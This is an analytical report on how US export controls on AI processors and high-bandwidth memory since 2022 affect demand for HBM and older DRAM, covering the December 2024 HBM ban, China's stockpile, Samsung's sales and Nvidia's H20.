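# Export controls on advanced chips and their effect on demand for high-bandwidth memory and legacy memory

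## Memory chips, AI processors and what the controls are thought to do to demand

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors that train and run the most capable AI models, and since December 2024 it has also restricted sales of the fast memory used in those processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. A company needs a licence from BIS to sell a listed item to China, and BIS presumes it will refuse applications for the most sensitive items.

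The controls are commonly expected to make China a smaller market for advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it has fewer AI processors and no legal way to buy the memory. Chinese buyers are then expected to turn to older or slower memory, and the resulting loss of computing power is expected to slow Chinese AI. Any one of these effects could fail to occur even if the others do. The market data are easy to misread because a worldwide AI boom has also been changing the same prices and quantities.

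### DRAM and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's working memory, which holds data while the processor uses it. Each cell stores one bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second. The cells lie in a grid of crossing wires, called wordlines in one direction and bitlines in the other. To read data, the chip switches on one wordline, and every cell along it passes its charge to a bitline. A row of amplifiers captures the result, and the chip sends out the part the processor requested. A die, which is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, holds many of these grids, grouped into banks.

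In an ordinary computer, the DRAM is on separate chips some distance from the processor, and data travel between them over a fairly narrow set of wires on a circuit board. HBM uses the same kind of memory cell but a much wider path. The manufacturer stacks DRAM dies, usually 8 or 12 of them, and connects them with through-silicon vias, tiny vertical wires that run through the dies. The stack rests on a base die, which *DL-PIM* (2025) describes as holding the interface to the processor, the landing area for the vertical wires and the test circuits. The finished stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with far finer wiring than a circuit board allows. Each DRAM die has several independent channels, up to eight in HBM2 according to *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), so the whole stack can deliver data at once.

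HBM4, the newest generation sold in volume, has 2,048 data lines per stack and moves up to 2 terabytes per second (TB/s), twice the rate of HBM3, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026). That is about 8 gigabits per second on each line, an ordinary rate for modern memory, so the stack's speed comes from the number of lines. Patooghy (2025), in *On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures*, puts the speed gain over memory outside the processor's package at about a factor of ten.

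SK hynix of South Korea developed HBM with the American chip designer AMD and produced the first chip in December 2013, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). The first product to use it, in 2015, was a graphics chip mainly for video games. Nvidia followed with a data-centre processor in 2016, and the large AI processors have used HBM ever since. An HBM stack has to be mounted next to a processor, a difficult step called packaging, so a Chinese processor maker needs packaging as well as memory. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* (December 2024) puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of world capacity for the leading packaging method at about 90%, and TSMC is unlikely to offer that service to China's main AI firms.

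### The limit that memory sets

A language model works in two stages. In prefill it reads the whole prompt together, and in decode it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, explain why these stages load a processor differently. During prefill the processor applies each weight (a number fixed by training) to every token of the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. During decode it uses the weights for only one token before it has to fetch them again.

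A processor that serves one request at a time therefore cannot write faster than it can read the weights:

tokens per second ≤ B ÷ W

Here B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and W is the number of bytes of weights that the model reads for each token. A model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each has W = 70 GB. Memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s therefore allows at most 1,600 ÷ 70, or about 23, tokens a second, and 4 TB/s allows about 57. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives 2.04 TB/s for Nvidia's A100, a processor from 2020, and about 4 TB/s for the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

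Extra arithmetic power changes neither ceiling. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so it needs roughly 150 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic units busy, while decoding for a single user requires only one or two per byte.

Developers can get around the limit in several ways, each of which also helps them work with slower memory. They can store the weights in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the same model shrinks to 35 GB and the ceiling at 1.6 TB/s doubles to about 46 tokens a second, not far short of what 4 TB/s allows with the larger weights. They can also build a mixture-of-experts model, which needs memory capacity more than speed because it uses only some of its weights for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, one of the models that Patel and Singh tabulate, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. At two bytes each, the memory has to hold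 about 93 GB, but a single request reads only about 26 GB per token.

The operator can also serve many requests together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user. This raises total output far above the single-user ceiling. The gain is limited because each request has its own key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far, which the processor has to reread for every token. For Llama 3 70B with 128,000 tokens of text, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 42.9 GB. Added to 70 GB of weights, this lowers the single-user ceiling from 57 tokens a second to about 35 at 4 TB/s, and from 23 to about 14 at 1.6 TB/s. An operator can also split a model across several processors and add up their bandwidths, though communication between them adds some overhead. Two and a half processors at 1.6 TB/s have the combined bandwidth of one at 4 TB/s, so a buyer who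 does this ends up wanting more memory chips, but slower ones.

Measured speeds fall below the theoretical limit, and the gap is wider on fast hardware. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one request on four Nvidia processors. With one of these models and a short context, the slow-memory L4 reached about 81% of its limit and the H100 reached 27%. The H100 had eleven times the L4's bandwidth but ran only about four times as fast. Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to the time the host computer spends launching many small operations. To test this, Chen recorded the operations once and replayed them as a block, which made the H100 1.26 times as fast. That is still only about a third of its limit, so most of the gap must have other causes or need other remedies. Larger models should come closer to the limit, since each operation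 moves more data. Still, a processor with 40% of another's bandwidth is not necessarily 40% as fast, so memory speeds alone are not enough to estimate a loss of AI output.

### Who makes HBM

Nearly all HBM comes from SK hynix, its South Korean rival Samsung Electronics, and Micron of the United States. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of the market, by revenue:

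| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| July–September 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| October–December 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| January–March 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| April–June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Jie (2026) reports in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* that Samsung's jump in the second quarter of 2026 came from larger shipments of its latest HBM to global technology companies. HBM3E still brought in most of the industry's revenue, but Samsung expected HBM4 to make up more than 60% of its own HBM sales in the second half of the year.

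China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), does not appear in these figures, although its share of total DRAM revenue rose from 4% to 10% over the same year. Measured in wafers instead of revenue, the three leaders account for 97% of HBM production, according to AI Frontiers. By either measure, a US rule that binds these three companies covers almost the whole market. Two of them are Korean, and BIS applies its controls to them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign firms make with American equipment.

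### The controls since October 2022

BIS has built up the controls in steps, and has sometimes gone back on them.

- October 2022: BIS required licences for exports to China of certain advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer products, as Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) records.
- October 2023: BIS kept the China-wide requirements and closed loopholes in them, with effect from 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
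- April 2024: BIS updated the technical specifications of the controlled items, a change that GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) notes.
- December 2024: BIS placed advanced HBM itself under a country-wide control, added equipment for making HBM and other DRAM, and listed 140 more companies and organisations, as set out in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced computing, which it declined to enforce from May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
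- September 2025: BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended the rule in November; BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
- January 2026: BIS opened a route for licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, following a presidential decision of December 2025 that the Congressional Research Service (2026) examines.
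- May 2026: BIS stated in guidance that the licence requirement covers any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever it is located, as Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports; lawyers regarded this as a clarification, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*
- November 2026: BIS began to require licences for processors in data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power remotely, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the data-centre control leaves out HBM sold as a separate part.

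During the 26 months between the first rule and December 2024, the US restricted processors, but Chinese firms could still buy HBM. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, they acquired "massive volumes" of it. This period is useful for studying memory because the processor ban was in force without a memory ban.

### Legacy memory and conventional DRAM

The term "older memory" is imprecise because it covers several products with different buyers. Conventional DRAM means all DRAM that is not HBM, including the current types, DDR5 for servers and personal computers and LPDDR5 for phones and other devices with limited power. Legacy memory is the older part of conventional DRAM, mainly DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4, which is still used in televisions, cars, industrial equipment and cheaper computers.

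Older generations of HBM, such as HBM2, are not legacy memory in this sense, because they are still stacks on an interposer. LPDDR5 is not legacy memory either, though it is slower than HBM. If a Chinese designer replaces HBM3 with HBM2E or LPDDR5, demand shifts to slower memory, but demand for DDR4 does not directly rise. A shortage of DDR4 does not show that AI processors are using it.

### Four mechanisms

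The claim that controls reduce China's demand for HBM and push it towards other memory combines four mechanisms. Each mechanism, if it is operating, should have different observable effects on the market.

| Mechanism | Expected quantities | Expected prices |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on processors removes derived demand for HBM | Fewer stacks go into processors for China; world output falls only if other buyers do not take the stacks | HBM gets cheaper, unless makers are already sold out |
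| A ban on HBM blocks sales while the wish to buy remains | Buyers stockpile beforehand; legal sales then collapse; smuggling and domestic production grow | Chinese buyers pay more than the world price |
| Designers substitute other memory | Processor makers buy more of the permitted types, after the time it takes to redesign a chip | The substitutes get dearer |
| Manufacturers reallocate wafers | Output of HBM and of conventional DRAM moves in opposite directions | Conventional DRAM gets dearer when wafers leave it and cheaper when they return |

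Demand for HBM is almost entirely derived demand, meaning that it exists only because somebody wants the product containing the part. Almost all HBM buyers make AI processors or similar chips. HBM is also the most expensive part of the package. Wang puts it at half the cost of an Nvidia H100, with the processor die and packaging together making up 40%. CSIS gives a similar figure for Nvidia's chips and attributes it to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, so the widely repeated figure of half may rest on only a few original estimates. Each Nvidia processor that China cannot buy removes an order for several HBM stacks. Neither the order nor its loss would appear in figures for memory sales to China, because Nvidia has the stacks mounted in Taiwan.

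A Chinese company that cannot get an Nvidia processor may order one from Huawei, and that processor also needs HBM. A ban on processors alone can therefore raise Chinese chip designers' demand for HBM while reducing the amount Nvidia needs for processors sold to China. The net effect on HBM demand depends on how many domestic processors replace foreign ones and how much HBM each contains.

These effects are unlikely to be visible in world totals. Wang reports that SK hynix and Micron had sold their HBM output until late 2025, and Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency, which expects a shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. During a shortage, stacks that do not go to China go to other buyers, so the controls can change who gets the memory while hardly changing how much the makers sell.

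A ban on HBM itself works differently because it leaves the reason for buying in place. The price inside China should reveal whether demand has continued, since it would be low if Chinese firms had lost interest and high if they still wanted HBM but could not buy it legally. Efforts to get around the ban also indicate continued demand. AI Frontiers reports large purchases before the December 2024 rule took effect, and later shipments in which Taiwanese firms loosely attached HBM to simple chips so that buyers in China could remove it.

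Substitution is the mechanism that most directly links controls to demand for slower memory. The bandwidth calculation shows that it would reduce performance least in processors built for prefill, which depends mainly on arithmetic, and in those that serve large batches or models with few active weights. Huawei's designs are the main test of this mechanism. Substitution should increase demand for whichever memory the designer picks, which need not be DDR4 or any other legacy memory.

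The effects of export controls and the AI boom are easiest to confuse in the allocation of wafers, because HBM and conventional DRAM compete for the same factories. When AI companies order more HBM, manufacturers move wafers to it and make less conventional DRAM, which then becomes more expensive. This crowding out can happen without export controls. A ban that lost the Korean makers their Chinese HBM customers would, by itself, free wafers for conventional DRAM and push its price down. A rise in conventional DRAM prices outside China is therefore weak evidence for an effect of the controls, and appears to be evidence that something larger is pushing prices up. Two sources explain the tight DRAM market without relying on the controls. AI Frontiers attributes the rise in DRAM prices at the end of 2025 largely to the AI industry's demand for HBM. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박,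 2026), a Korean news report on the third quarter of 2026, attributes the shortage of older DRAM to the three leading manufacturers' shift to advanced production processes.

The controls could still raise conventional DRAM prices in one way. If Chinese processor makers cannot import HBM, CXMT has a reason to switch some of its wafers from conventional DRAM to HBM. With a tenth of world DRAM revenue, CXMT is now large enough for the lost supply to be noticeable, though it would be hard to distinguish from the effects of what Samsung, SK hynix and Micron do.

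HBM prices are an imprecise measure of how the controls affect demand. Makers sell most HBM under contracts agreed well in advance, so the price can stay flat through a shortage. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) calls 2026 a pricing pause and forecasts a sharp rise in 2027.

### Legal sales and demand

In economics, demand is the amount buyers would take at each price, while sales are the amount they actually buy. In an open market, sales reveal something about demand because buyers willing to pay the price get the goods. A ban breaks that connection. Suppose Chinese firms would buy five million stacks of high-bandwidth memory a year at the world price. If a rule cut legal sales to zero, the sales figures would suggest that the market had disappeared, but demand at that price would still be five million stacks.

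Before a ban, sales can instead overstate how much memory China uses. According to Wang, Chinese processors accounted for about 1% of world HBM consumption in 2024, yet China brought in 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue. If both figures measured the same thing, Samsung would have had at most about 5% of the world market, but its share was several times that. Stockpiling would explain at least part of the difference, since a stack that Huawei bought in 2024 may go into a processor in 2026. Sales would then overstate China's use in the year before the rule and understate it in the years after, so comparing sales across those years would show a much steeper fall than the actual fall in use.

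The controls also do not account for all of the unmet demand. With HBM in short supply everywhere, Chinese firms would have had to wait and pay high prices even without the controls, probably behind Nvidia. Wang notes that Beijing had called on companies to favour domestic chips and that Chinese industry groups, responding to the December 2024 rule, warned their members that American chips were unreliable. If a company follows that advice, its demand for foreign chips has actually fallen, partly because of the controls and partly because of Chinese policy.

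Better evidence of a fall in demand would be a Chinese buyer declining to buy at the going price even though BIS has granted a licence and the seller has stock. Nvidia's licensed processors come closest to such a test.

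## The December 2024 ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China

Until the end of 2024, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia processors could still buy foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their own processors. Huawei and Baidu did so, mainly from Samsung. The Bureau of Industry and Security banned these sales in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule on chips and chipmaking equipment. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM.

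BIS justified the control by its effect on processors. Chinese AI processors depended on imported HBM, so cutting off the memory would slow China's attempts to replace Nvidia's products with its own.

### What the rule covers

Category 3A090 of US export law already covered AI processors. The rule added a paragraph, 3A090.c, for HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s/mm²). This density is a stack's bandwidth divided by the area it takes up. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. A limit on bandwidth alone would have been easier to get round, because a processor designer could have used more stacks that were smaller and slower at little extra cost. The definition also covers DRAM above the threshold that does not follow the industry's HBM standard.

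A seller needs a licence to send this memory to China, Macau, or any other country in a group that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. The requirement also applies to Chinese companies abroad. CSIS gives the example of Huawei, which cannot buy advanced HBM through a subsidiary in Vietnam. BIS presumes it will refuse an application unless the recipient in China belongs to a company headquartered outside these countries, such as a foreign firm that runs a factory in China. It presumes it will approve those applications.

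BIS applies the ban to Samsung and SK hynix through the foreign direct product rule, because both use American equipment. When it issued the ban, it also exempted exporters in 33 countries, including Japan, from some of its controls on chipmaking equipment. South Korea was not among the 33, and BIS offered no similar exemption for memory.

3A090.c does not cover HBM that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Only the limits on processors apply to sales of such a package to China, and BIS considered those limits sufficient. As a result, an Nvidia processor slow enough to meet them could legally be sold to China with the kind of memory that Huawei could no longer buy separately. A stack attached only to a control chip is still covered, because the definition expressly includes that combination.

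A licence exception also covers HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s/mm². The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a partner country, sell directly to the company that designed the chip, and ship the memory directly to the packaging site. Unless that site belongs to an American or allied company, it must send the finished chips back to the seller, who counts the stacks in them. If more than 1% are missing, the seller must find out why or report the shortfall to BIS within 60 days. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), explains that returning the chips lets the seller confirm that nobody has diverted the memory. The finished chip must also fall below the performance limits for AI processors, so Huawei cannot use the exception for its Ascend line.

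### The bandwidth density of one HBM2E stack

The two thresholds are easier to interpret with a real product. Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory* gives a bandwidth of 410 GB/s for one stack and a maximum size of 11 by 10 millimetres:

410 GB/s ÷ (11 mm × 10 mm) = 410 ÷ 110 ≈ 3.7 GB/s/mm²

This is nearly twice the density at which the control begins, and too high for the exception. A stack of this size would qualify only below 363 GB/s. The previous generation, HBM2, reaches 307 GB/s at the top speed in its standard. That is 2.8 GB/s/mm² on the same footprint, so BIS controls HBM2 but lets sellers use the exception. Officials confirmed to CSIS that they meant to allow HBM2 into China under strict checks. HBM3 and later generations are far above both thresholds.

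Not all published summaries of the rule classify HBM2E correctly. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) describes the ban as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E, but by Micron's figures it covers HBM2E as well. The difference matters because HBM2E was the type Chinese companies were buying. Huawei and Baidu both needed it for their AI processors, according to *Chinese companies are stockpiling HBM2E chips ahead of new U.S. export rules* (Tom's Hardware).

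Ordinary memory is far below the threshold of 2 GB/s/mm². Micron gives a bandwidth of 64 GB/s for a chip of GDDR6, the memory used on graphics cards. To reach the threshold, the chip would have to fit into 32 square millimetres, about a fifth of the size of its standard package. LPDDR5 is also well below the limit. Under the rule, Chinese processor designers can therefore still buy slower memory from anyone who will sell it. This makes a shift towards slower memory possible, but does not show that one happened.

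### The stockpile

Chinese companies had plenty of warning of the ban. Before the rule came out, Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei, Baidu and Tencent were stockpiling Samsung's HBM2E. Chinese customers supplied about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. Wang gives a lower figure of 20% in a December 2024 article, which was published too early to cover what followed the ban.

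Two estimates put the total supplied to China at 13 million stacks, but they break it down differently. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance date, and that other makers and other routes supplied the rest. AI Frontiers also gives 7 million for that month, but attributes the other 6 million to earlier purchases from Samsung by Huawei and Baidu. In Patel and colleagues' breakdown, the remaining 6 million consists of 4.4 million direct sales by Samsung and 1.6 million from other makers and routes.

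| Stacks (millions) | Patel and colleagues | AI Frontiers |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2–31 December 2024 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Samsung, at other times | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Other makers and routes | 1.6 | none given |
| Total | 13.0 | 13.0 |

The 6 million in the second column equals the sum of the 4.4 million and 1.6 million in the first. Most likely, both totals come from the same SemiAnalysis data, and AI Frontiers credited all the stacks to Samsung. If so, the matching totals of 13 million are the same estimate and don't corroborate each other. The 1.6 million also seems to include some stacks that reached China after the ban, so not all of the 13 million is strictly a stockpile.

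Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.625 million processors, which matches the 1.6 million in both sources. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every stack ends up in a working product. AI Frontiers assumes elsewhere that seven in ten packaged processors work. At that rate, the same memory would yield about 1.14 million working processors.

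Samsung's DRAM revenue was large enough to include the sale of seven million stacks in 29 days. AI Frontiers values the purchase at more than $1 billion. Samsung's DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was $11.25 billion, up 5.1% from the previous quarter, according to TrendForce figures published by TechPowerUp (2025). The December purchase would be about 9% of that revenue, and more than the entire increase from the previous quarter. TrendForce also noted that Samsung began concentrated HBM shipments only towards the end of the year, which is consistent with a late rush of orders.

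Samsung could not have made all this memory in December. If the stacks were eight dies high, they contained 56 million DRAM dies. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most about 640 dies of 110 square millimetres, so the order would have taken at least 87,000 wafers even with no waste. DRAM dies take months to make before they can be stacked, so most of these stacks must already have been in stock or in production when BIS announced the rule. This suggests that the months of warning contributed as much to the stockpile as the final 29 days.

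### What happened to the memory makers' sales

The three makers stood to lose very different amounts from the ban. Tom's Hardware reported that Micron had already stopped selling HBM to China and that SK hynix was concentrating on newer generations for Nvidia and similar customers. The ban had little visible effect on SK hynix's sales. HBM brought in more than 40% of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024 and was still growing strongly, according to The Korea Times (2025). Micron's share of the HBM market also held steady until the spring of 2026.

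Samsung was the HBM maker exposed to the ban, because it had struggled to qualify its best HBM with Nvidia and sold older HBM to Chinese customers instead. Daum's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* reports that on Samsung's January 2025 earnings call, the executive Kim Jae-june warned about the export controls and a "temporary demand gap" as large customers waited for an improved version of HBM3E. Samsung's HBM sales fell in the first quarter, and Samsung (2025) attributed the fall to the same two causes.

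The customers who were waiting are unlikely to have been Chinese, since Huawei and Baidu were using HBM2E and were already barred from buying HBM3E, so the ban probably didn't cause that part of the fall. It was at least partly responsible for the fall in Chinese demand. Ryu Young-ho, an analyst at NH Investment & Securities quoted in Fidelity's *Samsung Q1 profit to drop 21% on weak AI chip sales*, estimated that Chinese demand for AI chips dropped in the first quarter because buyers had placed their orders early.

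Samsung did not say how much of the fall came from each cause, but the stockpile estimates can be used to roughly separate purchases that Chinese buyers brought forward from purchases that the ban prevented. If the 4.4 million stacks Samsung sold outside December all went to China during the nine months in which, according to AI Frontiers, the US government was signalling its intentions, China bought about 490,000 a month. At this rate the 7 million stacks from December would last a little over 14 months, until roughly the end of February 2026. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at 653,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would need 5.2 million stacks, a similar rate of about 435,000 a month.

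On these figures, Chinese buyers would have ordered little HBM from Samsung in 2025 even if BIS had withdrawn the rule in January. Most of that year's drop in sales occurred because they had already bought the HBM they needed from Samsung. The ban itself should reduce sales mainly from 2026 onward. These conclusions depend on the accuracy of the estimates. Some of the earlier purchases were stockpiling, so normal use may have been lower than estimated and the stock may have lasted longer. Faster growth in Chinese processor output would have used up the stock sooner.

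Samsung's second-quarter results are harder to interpret. Fortune's *Samsung projects a 56% plunge in operating profit* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the company forecast the fall and blamed it on an inventory write-down and US restrictions on advanced AI chips for China. By then Washington had also stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 processor to China. The fall may therefore reflect both the direct ban on memory and lost demand for memory used in restricted processors. The ban may also have contributed to the write-down, because memory made for a customer who can no longer buy it loses value if nobody else wants it.

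Even in a shortage, stacks that cannot be sold to China do not always find another buyer. HBM3E was scarce in 2025, but Samsung's Chinese customers had been buying HBM2E, which the makers of the newest processors no longer wanted. Samsung needed time and a better product to replace those sales. It had replaced them by the second quarter of 2026, when its share of HBM revenue was more than double that of a year earlier.

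In the first quarter of 2025, Chinese customers bought extra chips other than HBM from Samsung to get ahead of US tariffs, according to The Star's *Samsung chip profit hurt by export controls, falling prices* (2025). Nothing suggests that these chips were replacing HBM in AI processors.

### TrendForce's forecast and the outcome

On 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced the rule, the market research firm TrendForce published *Latest US Rules Targeting Direct Export of HBM Will Hinder Development* (2024). The firm expected Chinese processor designers to have to rely on domestic HBM, which would make it much harder for them to grow. It expected the foreign makers to adjust by supplying more memory for Nvidia's H20 or by making more conventional DRAM.

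In the following year, the first prediction came true late, if at all. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025, an increase of nearly 60% in the first year of the ban. Foreign memory made this increase possible. In February 2026, AI Frontiers still described Huawei as relying mainly on stockpiled Samsung HBM. TrendForce was probably right about the direction of the effect, but its summary left out the stockpile, and 7 million stacks were sold in the four weeks after the summary appeared.

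The prediction about conventional DRAM came true briefly. In February 2025, TechPowerUp reported that TrendForce saw suppliers moving DDR4 and some HBM production back to DDR5 for servers. TrendForce attributed the shift to computer and phone makers using up their inventories instead of buying. The export rule may have contributed by leaving Samsung with idle HBM lines, but the figures don't isolate that effect. By the end of 2025, production was moving the other way because AI companies wanted more HBM than manufacturers could supply. The US government itself closed off the H20 as an outlet for HBM for part of 2025.

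### Signs of unmet demand

China still appears to have wanted foreign HBM after the ban. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese officials asked the United States to relax the HBM controls during the 2025 trade talks. The officials did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC's factories, which suggests that Beijing considered memory a tighter constraint than either. But negotiators may also ask for what they think they can get, so the request is weaker evidence of China's priorities than of its demand for HBM.

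Some foreign HBM also continued to reach China outside the rules in early 2025. By September, Patel and colleagues believed that the main channel had closed, because the revenues of the firms involved had returned to normal, but they did not rule out other channels. AI Frontiers considers further diversion likely because foreign stacks are much better than Chinese ones, though this is an inference from the incentive rather than a count of diverted stacks. Such trade shows that some buyers in China would pay enough to cover the legal risk, but not how many stacks Chinese companies would buy in an open market.

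SemiAnalysis forecasts give a rough idea of China's possible unmet demand for high-bandwidth memory. In 2026, China would have enough processor dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs, but enough Chinese-made memory for only about 300,000. At eight stacks each, the other 4.7 million would need about 38 million stacks, nearly three times everything China had gathered up to then.

Even without the ban, Chinese firms probably could not have bought close to that amount during a worldwide shortage. The 38 million is better read as an upper limit on what Huawei could have used than as a measure of the supply lost to the ban.

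### Has the rule worked?

Patel and colleagues argue that during 2025 high-bandwidth memory replaced processor dies as the main limit on Huawei's production of Ascend AI chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was increasing its output of dies, and Huawei still had a large stock made by TSMC. They estimated that Huawei had enough dies for about 1.175 million Ascends that year, but only enough memory for the 805,000 they expected it to make. They forecast that without smuggling, production would fall in 2026 once Huawei ran out of foreign-made memory stacks.

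The forecast that memory would run short by the end of 2025 fits a little awkwardly with the same source's estimate of a 13-million-stack stockpile. The 910Cs made in 2025 would use 5.2 million stacks, or about 7.5 million if three in ten packages failed. For the forecast to hold, the rest would have to go into older Ascend models, other companies' processors and further losses. That is possible but leaves little room for error, and AI Frontiers' description of Huawei's supply in February 2026 suggests that the stock lasted somewhat longer. A later shortage would delay the ban's effect but not remove it, because Chinese firms cannot legally refill the stockpile.

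AI Frontiers agrees that the controls are having an impact but criticises how BIS designed them. Its main complaint is that nine months of signals and a further month before compliance gave Chinese firms time to buy enough memory for well over a year. It argues that BIS should in future give as little notice as possible and put speed ahead of winning every ally's agreement. It also criticises the HBM rule's exclusion for memory already packaged with a processor, which created an opening for diversion. Finally, it wants BIS to close gaps in the equipment controls and restrict CXMT, two measures that would affect how soon China can make its own HBM.

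If BIS had required compliance on the day it announced the ban, the 7 million stacks sold in December could not legally have gone to China. Those stacks were enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs before losses, more than Huawei was expected to make in all of 2025. But buyers who expected an immediate ban would have placed more of their orders in the autumn, so the stockpile would have shrunk by less than 7 million stacks. To prevent the stockpile altogether, the US government would have had to keep its plans out of the press for most of 2024.

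BIS said it staggered the compliance dates to give companies time to classify their products and adapt. The US government also wanted allies' support, since controls on equipment fail if Japanese or Dutch companies sell what American ones cannot. CSIS quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, making this argument. It is weaker for memory, because BIS could bind Samsung and SK hynix without South Korea's consent. But BIS did need the two companies' cooperation, because it has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports and depends on companies to police their own sales. A ban that stranded finished goods in Samsung's warehouses overnight would have been a poor start to that relationship. It remains unclear whether avoiding this was worth 7 million stacks.

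The exclusion for packaged memory is difficult to remove. Every advanced AI processor contains HBM, so a ban on packaged HBM would amount to a ban on the processors, including those the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell. AI Frontiers instead suggests that BIS warn chipmakers and packaging firms about orders for products whose memory a buyer could easily remove, and that it investigate the companies that supplied such products. It also supports rewarding whistleblowers with money from penalties, as two US senators proposed in an April 2025 bill, and increasing BIS's budget by 60%, to $303 million. These measures would make diversion harder but would not affect the stacks that China bought legally, which were most of the 13 million.

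The licensed sale of Nvidia's H200 complicates the case for the ban, since it gives Chinese companies fast memory already built into a processor. AI Frontiers nevertheless thinks that the two policies can support each other. The H200 sales were partly meant to draw Chinese customers away from Huawei, and Huawei is a weaker competitor if it cannot get good memory. This argument holds only while Chinese HBM remains scarce, and forecasts of that supply differ widely. For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, while AI Frontiers, writing five months later, expected Chinese makers to produce about 7 million. Two million stacks would be enough for about 250,000 Ascend 910Cs before losses, while 7 million would allow about 600,000 working processors after losses, close to the number of 910Cs that Huawei was expected to make with foreign memory in 2025.

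## Nvidia's processors for China and the memory inside them

Chinese companies can still legally obtain foreign HBM inside processors that US rules allow, because the December 2024 ban covers only separate stacks. When the US government changes the licensing of Nvidia's processors, it therefore changes how much HBM can enter China. These changes directly test derived demand, meaning how demand for HBM depends on demand for the processors that contain it. They also make it possible to see how much Chinese companies buy when sales are allowed, which can't be observed under a ban. Twice, Nvidia had both licences and processors to sell, but Chinese buyers took very few.

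### The H20 and the licence requirement of April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits that BIS set in October 2023. Those limits applied to arithmetic power, so Nvidia reduced it and kept the memory fast. An H20 has 96 gigabytes (GB) of HBM3 in six stacks, more than the 80 GB in a standard H100. It is therefore good at decode, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), objected on these grounds in a July 2025 letter. He wrote that the H20 outperformed anything Huawei could make, particularly in its memory (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

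On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could not avoid it by changing only the chip's processing power. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, about a tenth of its revenue, all from before the new requirement. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supplies it had already agreed to buy. According to Nvidia's statement, as carried by TipRanks, the company could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. It expected to lose another $8 billion in sales the next quarter, according to a summary of *NVIDIA Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

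The lost sales can be converted into a rough quantity of memory. Nvidia does not publish a price for the H20, but $12,000 is near the bottom of the range commonly quoted. At that price, the $10.5 billion lost over the two quarters gives:

$10.5 billion ÷ $12,000 = 875,000 processors

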